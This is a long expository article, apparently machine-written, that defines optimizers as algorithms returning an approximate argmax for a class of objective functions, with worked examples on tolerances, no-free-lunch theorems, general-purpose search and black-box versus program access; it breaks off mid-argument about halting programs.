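# Optimizers as algorithms that take an objective function and return an approximate argmax

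## Objective functions, argmax and approximate solutions

Mathematical optimization is the study of how to find the best option in a set, where a numerical score determines which option is best. Engineers use its methods to design lighter structures, statisticians use them to fit models to data, and economists describe people and firms as choosing whatever best serves their goals. In all these fields, the word "optimizer" can refer loosely to an algorithm, a software package, a person or even a natural process such as evolution. Under a narrower definition, which matches how numerical software works, an optimizer is an algorithm that takes an objective function as input and returns an option at which that function is approximately as large as possible. Several terms in this definition need to be made precise before anyone can tell whether a given algorithm meets it.

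### Scores and the options that attain them

An objective function f gives each option in a set X a score, usually a real number. The options may be moves in a chess position, settings of a machine, or all the numbers between 0 and 1. When the scores are real numbers, mathematicians write f: X → ℝ, where ℝ is the set of real numbers. The maximum of f is its largest score, and the argmax (short for "argument of the maximum") is the option, or the set of options, with that score. If a traveller rates three trains at 4, 9 and 6, the maximum is 9 and the argmax is the second train, which is what the traveller needs to know.

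Some fields use costs or errors and look for the smallest value. Minimizing f is the same task as maximizing −f, because the minus sign reverses the order of the scores without changing the options. For example, f(x) = −x⁴ + 3x − 5, where x may be any real number, has a maximum of about −2.96 at x ≈ 0.91. The function −f(x) = x⁴ − 3x + 5 has a minimum of about 2.96 at the same x.

An argmax may contain several options or none. The cosine function on the interval from 0 to 4π reaches its maximum of 1 at 0, 2π and 4π, and for a constant function every option belongs to the argmax. The function f(x) = x on the whole real line has an empty argmax because it grows without limit. The arctangent is bounded, but its argmax is also empty because its values approach π/2 without reaching it. The argmax always contains at least one option when the set of options is finite and non-empty, or when the function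 is continuous on a closed, bounded interval.

For a finite list of options, a few lines of code are enough to find the argmax by trying everything:

```python
def argmax(candidates, score):
    best = candidates[0]
    for option in candidates[1:]:
        if score(option) > score(best):
            best = option
    return best
```

The program takes two arguments, the candidates and the scoring function. With the candidates −1, 0, 1 and 2 and the function f from above, the scores are −9, −5, −3 and −15, and the program returns 1. If candidates tie for the highest score, it returns the earliest in the list, because a later candidate must score strictly higher to replace it. *Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (Hedges, 2018) uses a variant, written in Haskell, that returns every candidate that scores at least as high as all the others.

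### Functions that take functions

The argument `score` is a function, which makes `argmax` a higher-order function. In *Higher-Order Game Theory*, Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015) define a higher-order function as one whose domain is a set of functions, and note that economists have long used such functions without calling them that. Max takes a function from X to ℝ and returns a number, so its type is (X → ℝ) → ℝ. Integration has a similar type. Argmax takes the same input as max but returns a set of options, so its type is (X → ℝ) → P(X), where P(X) is the set of all subsets of X.

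A program that has to act, or print one answer, needs a single option. Adding a rule for ties, such as "take the earliest", turns the set-valued argmax into a function of type (X → ℝ) → X, at least where a maximum exists. Game theorists call a function of this type a selection function, and they allow any set R of outcomes in place of the real numbers. To count as an optimizer, a function of this type must also return an option with a high score. The type doesn't guarantee this, because it also includes functions that return the worst option and functions that ignore the scores and return the same option every time.

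In spidr, a numerical library for the programming language Idris, the type `Optimizer a` stands for functions of type (a → scalar) → a, apart from a wrapper around the computed values. Berkeley (2021), in *Optimize*, describes such a function as finding the value that "(approximately)" optimizes a scalar-valued function. The module declares two optimizers: grid search, which scores evenly spaced points, and L-BFGS, a standard method that works from chosen starting points. Both are marked in its notes as not yet implemented. The user first supplies the settings, such as the density and bounds of the grid, to obtain an `Optimizer`, which then takes the objective.

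optimizeR, a package for the statistical language R, wraps existing algorithms in a common interface. According to R Documentation's *Optimizer*, any R function can serve if it has an input for the objective, an input for the starting values and a slot for further arguments to the objective, and if it returns both the optimal value and the parameters that produce it. The output thus holds the maximum (or minimum) and a point of the argmax side by side. A setting with the values "min" and "max" chooses the direction. One example in the documentation runs the same algorithm on −x⁴ + 3x − 5 in both directions, from the starting value 2. Only the maximization has a correct answer, since this function falls without limit on both sides and has no minimum for any algorithm to find.

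### Global and local maxima

Starting values matter because many algorithms examine only a small part of the option space. A hill climber, for instance, begins at one point, compares it with its neighbours, moves to a better one and stops when no neighbour scores higher. It finds a local maximum, an option at least as good as all others within some distance of it. The argmax contains only global maxima, which are at least as good as every option in X.

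A function on the interval from 0 to 1 shows the difference:

g(x) = the larger of 1 − |x − 0.2| and 0.99 − |x − 0.8|

The objective function's graph has two straight-sided peaks, of height 1.00 at x = 0.2 and 0.99 at x = 0.8, with a valley between them at x = 0.505. A hill climber that starts to the right of the valley and takes small steps ends near 0.8, although the argmax is 0.2. Whether 0.8 is an *approximate* argmax depends on what "approximate" means.

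### Three kinds of tolerance

Some approximation error is unavoidable. The argmax of −x⁴ + 3x − 5 is the cube root of 3/4, which has infinitely many decimal digits, so a program that prints finitely many cannot give it exactly. *Exploiting Smoothness in Statistical Learning, Sequential Prediction, and Stochastic Optimization* (2014) states that computing an exact solution in finite time is almost always impossible for convex problems, in which every local minimum is also global. Exact optimization can be impossible even with only two options. Hedges works with payoffs that are infinite sums, represented as endless streams of digits. A program can read only finitely many digits, so it cannot determine whether two streams that agree so far differ later. Hedges therefore computes choices whose outcomes lie within a small error ε of the best.

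An approximate solution can be defined by a tolerance on the objective's value. *Stability and Continuity in Robust Linear and Linear Semi-Infinite Optimization* (2015) defines the ε-minimizers of f as all x with f(x) ≤ inf f + ε, where inf f is the largest number that no value of f falls below. For maximization, the condition becomes f(x) ≥ sup f − ε, where sup f is the smallest number that no value of f exceeds. Some functions that have no maximum still have points that meet this condition. The arctangent never reaches its supremum of π/2, but with ε = 0.01 every x ≥ 100 qualifies. The function f(x) = x has no upper bound, so no x qualifies for any ε.

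With a value tolerance of 0.02, the two-peaked function g has two separate ranges of acceptable answers, from 0.18 to 0.22 and from 0.79 to 0.81. The second peak is acceptable because its value is only 0.01 below the maximum, even though it lies 0.6 away from the true argmax on an interval of length 1.

A tolerance by location accepts an option if it lies within some distance δ of a point in the argmax. With δ = 0.05, the point 0.8 fails and 0.25 passes, although 0.25 scores only 0.95. The loss in score can be much larger on a steep function. If the sides of the first peak were a hundred times steeper and its tip stayed in place, the point 0.15 would still be within 0.05 of the argmax, but its score would drop to 0.34. Someone who cares about results will normally want a tolerance by value. A tolerance by location is better when the goal is to find the option itself, as when a physicist uses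 the best-fitting parameter to estimate a real quantity.

The remaining tolerance is by rank: what share of all options is at least as good as the answer? Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, uses this share to measure how strongly a process steers towards what it prefers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and rationality, counts the possible outcomes that rank equal to or above the one achieved, divides by the number of all outcomes, and converts the resulting share s into bits:

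optimization power = −log₂ s

Each additional bit halves the share. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), achieving the second best of eight outcomes gives s = 2/8, or 2 bits. The same formula applies to options ranked by their scores. A rank tolerance then accepts all answers whose share is small enough, such as any in the top 2%.

Infinite sets do not allow counting, so the share needs a probability distribution over the options. For g, with a uniform distribution over the interval, the three measures give quite different pictures:

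| x | g(x) | Shortfall in value | Distance from 0.2 | Share at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 18% | 2.5 |
| 0.505 | 0.695 | 0.305 | 0.305 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 2% | 5.6 |

The infinite entry follows from the formula. A single point in the interval from 0 to 1 has probability zero, so hitting the best one exactly would be infinitely surprising, as a comment on *draft introduction to optimization* explains.

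The number of bits depends on the chosen distribution. One that puts half of its weight between 0.19 and 0.21 would cut the figure for x = 0.8 from 5.6 bits to 1, with no change in the function or the answer. Rank also doesn't reflect how much better one option is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objects that the second best of three outcomes is assigned the same number of bits whether it almost equals the best or barely beats the worst. Tolerance by value reflects that difference, but it depends on the units of the score. If g is multiplied by 3, the argmax stays at 0.2, but the shortfall of the second peak grows from 0.01 to 0.03, so the peak no longer falls within a tolerance of 0.02. *game theory without argmax part 1* notes the same effect for utility functions, which economists use to score outcomes. Rescaling a utility function leaves an exact maximizer's choices unchanged,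 but it can change the choices of an agent that maximizes only up to a fixed slack.

Numerical analysts sometimes use a weaker test, which checks only that the slope of the function is at most ε. *Nonsmooth optimization using Taylor-like models* (2016) calls points that pass this test ε-stationary and distinguishes them from ε-optimal points, whose values are within ε of the best possible. On a smooth curve, the top of every peak passes the slope test, however low the peak, and so does the bottom of every valley. A small slope therefore doesn't show that a point is an approximate argmax unless we know more about the function, such as that it curves downward everywhere and so can have only one peak.

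### The full definition

What an algorithm can achieve depends on the functions it is given. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, one reader compares a climber that finds the top of a single hill with one that finds the highest peak in a mountain range. Both may reach equally rare heights on a single hill, but in the range the hill climber gets stuck on a local maximum, so the reader proposes defining optimization power relative to a class of spaces. Whether an algorithm counts as an optimizer also depends on the class of functions. On gently sloping functions with one peak, a hill climber with small steps succeeds from any starting point. If g is added to the class, the hill climber still succeeds at a value tolerance of 0.02, because both peaks are within the tolerance. At 0.005, it fails whenever it starts to the right of the valley.

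The definition also has to state whether the algorithm may read the objective's code or only ask for its value at chosen points. Another reader of the same post imagines a task with ten million binary digits in which no two neighbouring digits may differ. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so finding one counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization, yet a few lines of code can produce one. Yudkowsky replies that the task would be hard for someone who tried random strings on a tester whose workings were hidden. The task is easy for the code because its programmer knows the rule.

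The full definition therefore has four parts: an option space X, an objective class F of functions from X to ℝ, a tolerance, and a form of access to the objective. An optimizer relative to these four is an algorithm that, for *every* f in F, uses the permitted access to f and returns, after finitely many steps, an option in X that meets the tolerance. If A(f) stands for the option it returns and the tolerance is ε in value, the requirement reads

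f(A(f)) ≥ sup f − ε for every f in F.

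## Why the objective has to be an input

The definition requires success on every objective in a class F because, for any single objective f that has a maximum, some program outputs the argmax of f without optimizing anything. A simpler definition that required success only on f would count that program as an optimizer.

### Stored answers

The function −x⁴ + 3x − 5 has its maximum at the cube root of 3/4, and this program outputs an approximate argmax of it:

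```python
print(0.9086)
```

The score of 0.9086 is within a hundred-millionth of the maximum. The same trick works for any f that has a maximum. Either an option that attains the maximum has a finite description or, for a continuous function on the real numbers, a nearby number with finitely many digits meets the tolerance. A program that prints this description or number is correct for f, and it exists even if nobody knows which program it is. A test that checks only the output therefore passes both a program that compares thousands of options and a program with the answer typed in. The programmer may have needed a long search to find that answer, but the search happened before the program ran.

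If the objective changes to −x⁴ + 6x − 5, the argmax becomes the cube root of 3/2, or about 1.145. A numerical optimizer given the new function returns roughly this number, but the one-line program still prints 0.9086, which scores about 0.38 below the maximum. A program that ignores its input can succeed on a class of functions only if one option meets the tolerance for every function in the class. No option does if the class contains two functions with well-separated peaks.

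### Single questions and families of questions

Computability theory, which studies what algorithms can and cannot calculate, has a close parallel. *Undecidable problems* (Poonen, 2012) points out that no single yes-or-no question can be undecidable in the algorithmic sense, because some algorithm always outputs the correct answer, even if nobody knows which one. Mathematicians do not know whether any odd number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, but either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is correct. Only families of questions can be undecidable. The halting problem, for example, asks for any program p and any input x whether p eventually stops when it runs on x, and Turing proved that no algorithm answers all these questions correctly. The algorithm's input specifies which question to answer, just as an optimizer's input specifies which function to maximize.

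The same holds for Hedges's choice between two payoffs that are endless streams of digits. For any one pair of streams, a trivial program makes the exact choice, since at least one of "print the first option" and "print the second option" is right. But no single program can make the exact choice for every pair.

In *Computability of Optimizers*, Lee, Boche and Kutyniok (2023) prove a more general result. They write the score as F(x, y), where x is the option and the parameter y specifies one objective from a family. Their optimizer is a map G from each y to an option that maximizes F(x, y). If the best option jumps by a distance κ when y passes through a critical value, then under some technical conditions no algorithm can compute G or approximate it with an error below κ/2.

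A simple case is F(x, y) = xy, with x and y between −1 and 1. The best x is 1 when y is positive and −1 when y is negative, so κ = 2. A program that reads closer and closer approximations of y cannot always determine its sign in finite time, so it cannot guarantee an answer less than 1 away from the best x. Yet for any individual y, either a stored 1 or a stored −1 is correct. The optimal value, |y|, is also easy to compute. Lee and colleagues stress that the optimal value can be computable when the optimizer is not, and they show this for several standard problems. In this example, the difficulty disappears if the program only has to come close to the optimal value, say within 0.01. When y is close to zero, every x scores close to the maximum, so the program can read a few digits of y and then choose.

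### How wide the class has to be

Requiring an optimizer to handle every function in a finite class does not completely rule out stored answers. *Are problems in Quantum Information Theory (un)decidable?* (2011) points out that N yes-or-no questions have only 2^N possible tables of answers, one of which answers every question correctly. Similarly, a program can store one option for each function in a finite class and look up the function it receives. This program gets longer as the class grows. For a map with 1,000 towns, a table of the shortest routes between any two different towns has 999,000 entries, and one more town adds another 2,000. A route-finding algorithm has the same length for any number of towns, and it still works after somebody builds a new road.

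An infinite class of objective functions rules out lookup tables, because a program is finite, but it does not guarantee that the program searches. For example, the functions −x⁴ + bx − 5, with b any positive number, form an infinite class, and a program can maximize each of them by computing the cube root of b/4, without scoring any options. Under the definition, this program is still an optimizer relative to the class, because it takes b as input and returns the right option for every b.

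The class can thus be wider or narrower, and a narrow class has advantages. Whitley and Watson illustrate this with sorting in *Complexity Theory and the No Free Lunch Theorem*. In the worst case, any general method needs time proportional to N log N to sort N items. If the items are integers from 1 to 1,000 spread evenly over that range, a specialized method needs time proportional only to N. Algorithms for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities) fall between general and specialized methods. They accept any set of cities, but they exploit features of round trips and are useless for most other tasks.

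The broadest class contains all functions on a finite set of options. The loop that scores every option and keeps the best one works for this class, so an optimizer for all these functions exists. But the loop takes far too long for most practical problems. What can an algorithm achieve on all functions if it scores only some of the options?

### No free lunch

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves that all search algorithms have the same average performance over all possible objective functions. The option space X and the set Y of possible scores are both finite, so there are |Y|^|X| such functions. At each step, a search algorithm uses the options it has scored so far, and their scores, to select an option it has not yet scored. The result holds for every number of steps m and every performance measure that depends only on the sequence of the first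 m scores, such as the best score among them.

Three options a, b and c with scores of 0 or 1 are enough to see why. There are 2³ = 8 functions, and the table shows for each whether two queries find a score of 1:

| Scores of a, b, c | Query a and b | Query a and c | Query b and c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | no | no | no |
| 0, 0, 1 | no | yes | yes |
| 0, 1, 0 | yes | no | yes |
| 0, 1, 1 | yes | yes | yes |
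| 1, 0, 0 | yes | yes | no |
| 1, 0, 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1, 1, 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1, 1, 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Found | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Every pair of queries succeeds in three quarters of cases. Choosing the second query based on the first answer does not help. If an algorithm queries a and receives 0, four functions are still possible, and options b and c each score 1 in two of them. With more options and more possible scores, the scores already seen still carry no information about the others. Whitley and Watson describe a version of this argument by the computer scientist Joe Culberson, in which an adversary supplies the scores. When all functions are possible, the adversary may give any answer, whatever the earlier answers were.

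On average over all functions, hill climbing therefore finds high scores no faster than an algorithm that always moves downhill, and neither does better than picking options at random. An algorithm that beats random search on some set of functions must do worse than random search on the remaining ones.

The theorem also holds for some smaller classes of functions. In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved that all algorithms have the same average performance over a class, with every function equally likely, if and only if the class is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling a function's scores among the options always gives another function in the class. The three functions with exactly one score of 1 form such a class, and any two queries find the 1 in two of the three cases. Igel and Toussaint explain the result in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*.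 They also report that if n of the options are optimal and the class contains all such functions, every algorithm needs on average (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) queries to find an optimal one. For a million options with a single best one, this is about 500,000.

The class of functions whose scores never rise from a to b to c contains 0,0,0; 1,0,0; 1,1,0; and 1,1,1. It is not closed under permutation, because 0,1,0 is missing. An algorithm limited to one query finds a 1 in three of the four cases if it queries a, in two if it queries b, and in one if it queries c. Some algorithms are therefore better than others on this class, and the best ones use the fact that scores never rise.

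Few classes of functions are closed under permutation. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, derive a formula for their number. For three options and two scores, 15 of the 255 possible non-empty classes are closed. For eight options and two scores, 511 out of roughly 10^77 are. This count alone proves little about practice, since nobody draws problem classes at random, and Igel and Toussaint ask whether the rare closed classes might be the important ones. They argue against this on the grounds that, in practical option spaces, some options are neighbours and others are not. Engineers usually expect neighbouring settings of a machine to give similar results. Shuffling the scores destroys this similarity, so a class cannot be closed under permutation if it limits the difference in score between neighbours to less than the largest difference in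 score that its functions contain.

Whitley and Watson note that most functions are incompressible, meaning that no description of them is much shorter than a list of all their scores. *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result Does Not Hold* (Streeter, 2003) shows that the no free lunch theorem also fails when the functions' description length has a sufficiently low limit. Objectives that people write as formulas or short programs have short descriptions, so they are far from typical of all functions.

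However, structure justifies the choice of a particular algorithm only if the user knows that structure and reflects it in the algorithm, as Wolpert and Macready emphasize. For example, an algorithm that queries c first does badly on the functions whose scores never rise, even though the class has plenty of structure.

A stored answer is an extreme case of this. An algorithm that always queries the best option of one function f first performs perfectly on f, but across the class of all functions, its results on the others cancel this advantage. Wolpert and Macready note in a footnote that, for some probability distributions over functions, an algorithm could be certain to "luck out" in this way. They suggest excluding this case by considering only distributions that stay the same under at least some relabellings of the options. Like requiring success across a class, this is meant to deny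 credit for an answer the algorithm already contains.

### A chess program with its goal built in

Is a chess program an optimizer? It takes a position and returns a move, but its user does not give it the objective of winning. Many other programs that people call optimizers also do not take an objective as an argument.

Suppose a general game-playing program takes three inputs: the rules of a game, a position, and a function that scores final outcomes. It looks ahead through moves and replies and returns the move with the best prospects. A programmer then fixes the rules to those of chess and the scores to 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. The new program takes only a position, but it does the same calculations as before. It would be strange if making two inputs constant meant the program was no longer an optimizer.

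A chess program with a fixed goal can still be an optimizer under the definition. Each position p determines an objective function f_p, which scores every legal move by the result it leads to. The program is an optimizer relative to the family of these functions to the extent that its moves meet the tolerance. It cannot pursue other goals, such as losing as quickly as possible or winning at draughts. The objectives in a class can vary in the circumstances, the goal, or both, and the chess program handles variation only in the circumstances. For "optimizer" to imply a choice of goals, the objective class must include several goals.

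Further simplification can make the goal hard to find even in the code. A small program in *The ground of optimization* is a good test case. It calculates the square root of 2 by minimizing (x² − 2)², starting from x = 1. Its method, gradient descent, repeatedly moves x a short step in the direction in which the function falls. The main steps are these:

```python
objective = (x**2 - 2) ** 2
gradient = 4 * x * (x**2 - 2)
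x = x - 0.001 * gradient
```

The first line computes the objective, but no other line uses the result. The programmer worked out the slope by hand, and only the slope affects x. Deleting the first line therefore leaves the behaviour unchanged. Combining the other two gives a single line:

```python
x = 1.008 * x - 0.004 * x**3
```

Repeating this line produces the same sequence of numbers as the original program, apart from rounding, and approaches the square root of 2. The objective is no longer a separate part of the program, because the constants 1.008 and 0.004 combine it with the step size. Someone who knows how the line was derived can make it approach the square root of 3 by changing 1.008 to 1.012, but would have to derive a new line for a different kind of function. A last simplification replaces the whole loop with `print(1.41421356)`.

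All these versions give the right answer for one function, so that function alone cannot show which of them are optimizers. If the programs instead take a number n between 1 and 100 as input and minimize (x² − n)², the loop with a separate objective line qualifies as an optimizer for this class. So does the one-line version x = (1 + 0.004n)x − 0.004x³, even though its objective now appears only in the constants. The version that prints a fixed number does not qualify. The definition requires the input to determine the objective, but simplifying the internal calculations makes no difference as long as the answers remain correct. People who feel that the loop for n = 2 still optimizes and the print statement does not are judging the program's internal process. Their criterion is closer to explicit search, in which a system scores several options before choosing one.

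### Optimizers as systems that are easy to redirect

*A new definition of optimizer*, a proposal on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, defines an optimizer by how easily its goal can be changed. An optimizer scores unusually highly on some objective function, and for each of a very wide variety of other functions, a short, concrete change would turn it into something that scores unusually highly on that function. "Short" means considerably shorter than describing a system for the new function from scratch. Let L(g) be the length of the shortest description of a system that does well on g, and let L(g | s) be that length when the existing system s is available as a starting point. Then s is an optimizer if L(g | s) is much smaller than L(g) for many different functions g.

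A toaster makes toast well, but its heating wires and timer are little help in designing a machine that makes as many paperclips as possible. Describing that machine as a modified toaster is hardly easier than describing it from scratch, so the toaster is not an optimizer. A human is an optimizer, because a change in motivation could direct the same abilities towards making paperclips. The change has to be concrete, because if descriptions such as "this toaster, except that it is excellent at making paperclips" were allowed, any object would count as an optimizer.

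A reader of an earlier version objected that the proposal defined a "general optimizer". The reader argued that it would exclude a chess program full of chess-specific rules and stored openings, because nobody could easily adapt the program to draughts or Go. The author replied that if the program contains a planning or search algorithm, a programmer could keep that algorithm and replace the heuristics, game model and goals. The adaptation need not be easy, as long as the old system helps. The author was not sure whether an optimization algorithm with no potential for generalization could exist.

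The reply works for chess programs that contain a planner. It does not help with the single line for the square root of 2, which has the objective built into its constants. The later post discusses this problem, where the objective and the mechanism are so intertwined that changing one breaks the other. It suggests also counting as an optimizer anything whose most compact description is "the output of an optimizer that was trying to build such a system", but concedes that this seems ad hoc. Another difficult case is a huge collection of separate methods, one for each objective, with a switch that selects among them. The proposal would classify this as an optimizer, which the post considers probably a mistake but not a serious one, since such a system would be powerful anyway. The post settles on an informal version, in which an optimizer performs well on some objective function "for a reason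 that generalizes".

Stored answers also weaken the length comparison. If the task is to output one number, a from-scratch description never has to be longer than the number itself, and `print(1.145)` is shorter than the instruction to replace an optimizer's objective with −x⁴ + 6x − 5. The comparison is more plausible for systems that must respond well in many situations, because a table of stored responses would then be enormous. It must also account for running time, because a loop that tries every option is only a few lines long. If time did not matter, attaching this loop to a new objective would nearly always give a short description from scratch, and even the most sophisticated planner could save only those few lines.

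### General-purpose search

In 2022, the researcher John Wentworth described a related concept that he called general-purpose search. It takes a specification of a problem or goal, from a fairly broad range, and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. He started from the example of a man whose job involved very different tasks, most of which he did only once but still did decently. That ability also includes gathering information and carrying out plans, but general-purpose search covers only the planning.

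Wentworth calls this kind of search retargetable because changing only the goal specification redirects it to a different goal. His main example is A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path between two points in a network, such as two towns connected by roads. A* extends partial routes instead of generating complete routes and comparing them. For each town it has reached, it adds the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance remaining, and it always extends the route with the lowest total. If the estimate is the straight-line distance to the destination, a town 200 km along the route and 300 km from the destination has a total of 500 km. A* extends this route before one that has reached a town after 150 km with an estimated 450 km to go, for a total of 600 km. Because no road is shorter than a straight line, the first complete route to have the lowest total is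 a shortest one.

The user can give A* any start and destination without changing the code. The destination is part of the objective, which scores complete routes by length, although A* never scores most routes. In Wentworth's account, too, the goal specification is mainly the standard for judging the finished plan, and it does not specify how the process works internally.

This generality seems to conflict with the need for shortcuts. Efficient search relies on heuristics, rules of thumb for where to look first, and most heuristics are useful only for certain tasks. Straight-line distance, for example, doesn't help with moderating an online debate. Wentworth answers that heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance works for journeys between most pairs of towns because the same geography constrains them all. Similarly, someone with very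 little free time benefits from looking for a gap in their calendar first, whether they want to buy groceries, meet a friend or see a film. A program can therefore keep its heuristics when the goal changes, as long as the environment stays the same.

A planner can generate some heuristics automatically through problem relaxation. It temporarily ignores most of the constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses the solution as a guide to the full one. In a maze, ignoring the walls leaves a straight line from the start to the exit, and A* can use its length as the distance estimate. For a shopping trip, the planner can first consider only the available time, then add the opening hours and the frozen food.

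General-purpose search is consistent with the no-free-lunch results because it does not have to succeed on all functions. Wentworth notes that even solving every problem with a short specification would be computationally infeasible. An environment's shared constraints give a class of objectives structure that its shuffled versions lack, and heuristics can build this structure into the algorithm.

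Retargetability is also useful inside the search. A driver planning a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle can look for a good route to Sacramento and another from there to Seattle. Each half is a route-finding problem with its own destination, so the planner can call itself with new inputs. Let D_k(s, t) be the length of the shortest route from s to t that uses at most 2^k stretches of road. A recursive planner can calculate it from shorter routes by trying every possible midpoint m:

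D_k(s, t) = min over m of [D_{k−1}(s, m) + D_{k−1}(m, t)]

D_0(s, t) is the length of the direct road from s to t, zero if the two places are the same, and infinite if no direct road exists. Even if the user only asks for routes to Seattle, the calculation requires the shortest routes to many other places, which a routine with Seattle built in could not compute. The planner generates these intermediate objectives internally.

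Similarly, some chess programs have a fixed goal but contain a component that takes the objective as an input. To judge a move, the program has to work out the opponent's best reply. Many programmers use the same search routine for both players and reverse the sign of the scores at each turn, so the routine maximizes White's prospects at one level and Black's at the next.

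## Objectives supplied as black boxes and as programs

An optimizer may have black-box access to its objective, meaning it can only query the scores of individual options, or program access, meaning it also has the code that computes those scores. Program access is never worse, because running the code gives any score that a black-box query would return. How much better it is depends on the option space and the objective class.

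### Grid search on a cube

A typical black-box task is to tune n settings of a machine, each a number between 0 and 1. The option space is then the n-dimensional unit cube. If scores may change arbitrarily fast, no finite number of evaluations is enough, because a function that scores 0 at every tested point may still have a narrow spike between them. Fawzi (2019), in *Topics in Convex Optimisation*, therefore considers functions whose slope is at most L:

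|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · maxᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

If no setting changes by more than d, the score changes by at most Ld.

Grid search cuts each side of the cube into p equal parts, which gives pⁿ small cells, and scores the centre of every cell. The best option lies in one of these cells and differs from its centre by at most 1/(2p) in each setting. That centre therefore scores at most L/(2p) below the maximum. The shortfall is at most ε if p is at least L/(2ε), so about (L/(2ε))ⁿ evaluations are enough.

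With L = 2 and ε = 0.01, p is 100. One setting takes 100 evaluations, two take 10,000, and ten take 10²⁰. A computer that performs a billion evaluations per second would need about 3,000 years for ten settings. Halving the tolerance ε would multiply that time by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand.

A better algorithm cannot reduce this number much. Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, proves a matching lower bound by imagining an adversary who answers every query with a score of 0 and chooses the function only after the algorithm has stopped. In the example, cutting each side into 99 parts gives 99¹⁰ cells, or about 9 × 10¹⁹. If the algorithm makes fewer than 99¹⁰ − 1 queries and then returns an option, at least one cell contains neither a tested point nor the returned option. The adversary places a peak at the centre of this cell that falls with slope 2 to zero at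 the cell's edges, so its height is 2 × 1/198, or about 0.0101. All the earlier answers are still correct, but the returned option scores 0, which is below the maximum by more than the tolerance of 0.01.

Choosing the queries at random does not help. If the adversary picks the peak's cell at random, N queries and one final answer hit it with a probability of at most (N + 1)/99¹⁰. The no-free-lunch theorems do not apply to this class because of the slope limit, so some algorithms do better on it than others, but even the best one is subject to this bound in the worst case.

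### Why convexity removes the exponential cost

The adversary's strategy fails if −f is convex or, in other words, f is concave. The graph of a concave function never rises above any of its tangent planes. If g is the list of slopes at x, one for each setting, then every option y satisfies

f(y) ≤ f(x) + g · (y − x)

where the dot product multiplies each slope by the change in that setting and adds the results. An option that scores higher than x must make the last term positive, so it lies on the uphill side of x. One evaluation that returns both score and slope therefore rules out everything on the other side. If the slope is zero, x is already a maximum. An adversary who reports a score of 0 and a slope of 0 would end the search at once.

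Nesterov analyses a simple method that uses this fact. With the signs reversed for maximization, it takes a step of fixed length h in the steepest uphill direction and, if this leads out of the cube, returns to the nearest point inside. Let r be the distance from the current point x to a best option x*. A step changes r² by at most

h² − 2h · g · (x* − x)/|g|

As long as f(x) is more than ε below the maximum, g · (x* − x) is greater than ε, while |g| is at most L. With h = ε/L, each step therefore reduces r² by more than h². Since r² cannot become negative, the method reaches a point where f is within ε of its maximum after at most r²/h² steps, using the initial value of r². If the method starts at the centre of the ten-dimensional cube, r² is initially at most 2.5 and h is 0.005, so it needs at most about 100,000 steps, compared with 10²⁰ evaluations for grid search.

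The saving comes from concavity, not from the extra information about slopes. Without concavity, the adversary could report a slope of zero at every tested point and still hide a peak elsewhere.

### Reading a circuit

Boolean circuits show what an algorithm can gain from reading the objective. A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns n input digits, each 0 or 1, into one output digit. When the output is the score, maximizing it means finding an input that produces a 1, if one exists. If a black-box algorithm's queries have all returned 0 and at least two inputs remain untested, an adversary can place the only 1 at an untested input that the algorithm does not return. The algorithm therefore needs 2ⁿ − 1 queries in the worst case, about 10³⁰ for n = 100.

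The adversary needs only very small circuits for this. A circuit that outputs 1 for exactly one input can join all n digits by AND, with a NOT in front of each digit that has to be 0. Anyone who reads the circuit can get the solution directly from the positions of the NOT gates.

Solutions are harder to find for other circuits. What Nesterov calls the problem of stones is to decide whether n stones of given whole-number weights can be divided into two piles of equal weight. A circuit can take one bit per stone, which assigns the stone to a pile, then add up the weights in each pile and output 1 if the totals match. This circuit is not much larger than the list of weights, so a fast algorithm for maximizing circuits would also solve the problem of stones quickly.

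Dividing the stones is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would yield one for every problem in NP. Maximizing a circuit's output is at least as hard as dividing the stones, so it is also NP-hard.

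The black-box bound of 2ⁿ − 1 queries is proven, but no one has proved that an algorithm that reads the circuit must be slow. A polynomial-time algorithm for all circuits exists if and only if P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, but the question is open.

Formulas with real-valued inputs can be just as hard. Nesterov encodes stones with weights a₁ to aₙ in a polynomial, to be minimized over all real x₁ to xₙ:

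f(x) = Σxᵢ⁴ − (1/n)(Σxᵢ²)² + (Σaᵢxᵢ)⁴ + (1 − x₁)⁴

The first two terms together are never negative, and they are zero only if all the xᵢ² are equal. The last term is zero only if x₁ = 1, so f can be zero only if every xᵢ is 1 or −1. These signs assign the stones to piles, and the remaining term is zero only if the piles balance. For weights 3, 2 and 1, the point (1, −1, −1) gives f = 0. In general, the minimum is zero exactly when an equal division exists. Finding the minimum of f is NP-hard, even though f is smooth and its formula is short and fully readable.

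### Objectives on the natural numbers

A finite circuit can always be maximized by trying all its inputs, however long that takes. When the options are the natural numbers, even unlimited time is not enough. Consider the class of all programs that return 0 or 1 for every natural number. Programs that finish on every input are called total. For any program P, define

f(n) = 1 if P halts at exactly step n, and f(n) = 0 otherwise.

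A total program computes f(n) by running P for n steps and checking whether P halts on the last one. f always has a maximum, which is 1 if P halts and 0 otherwise.
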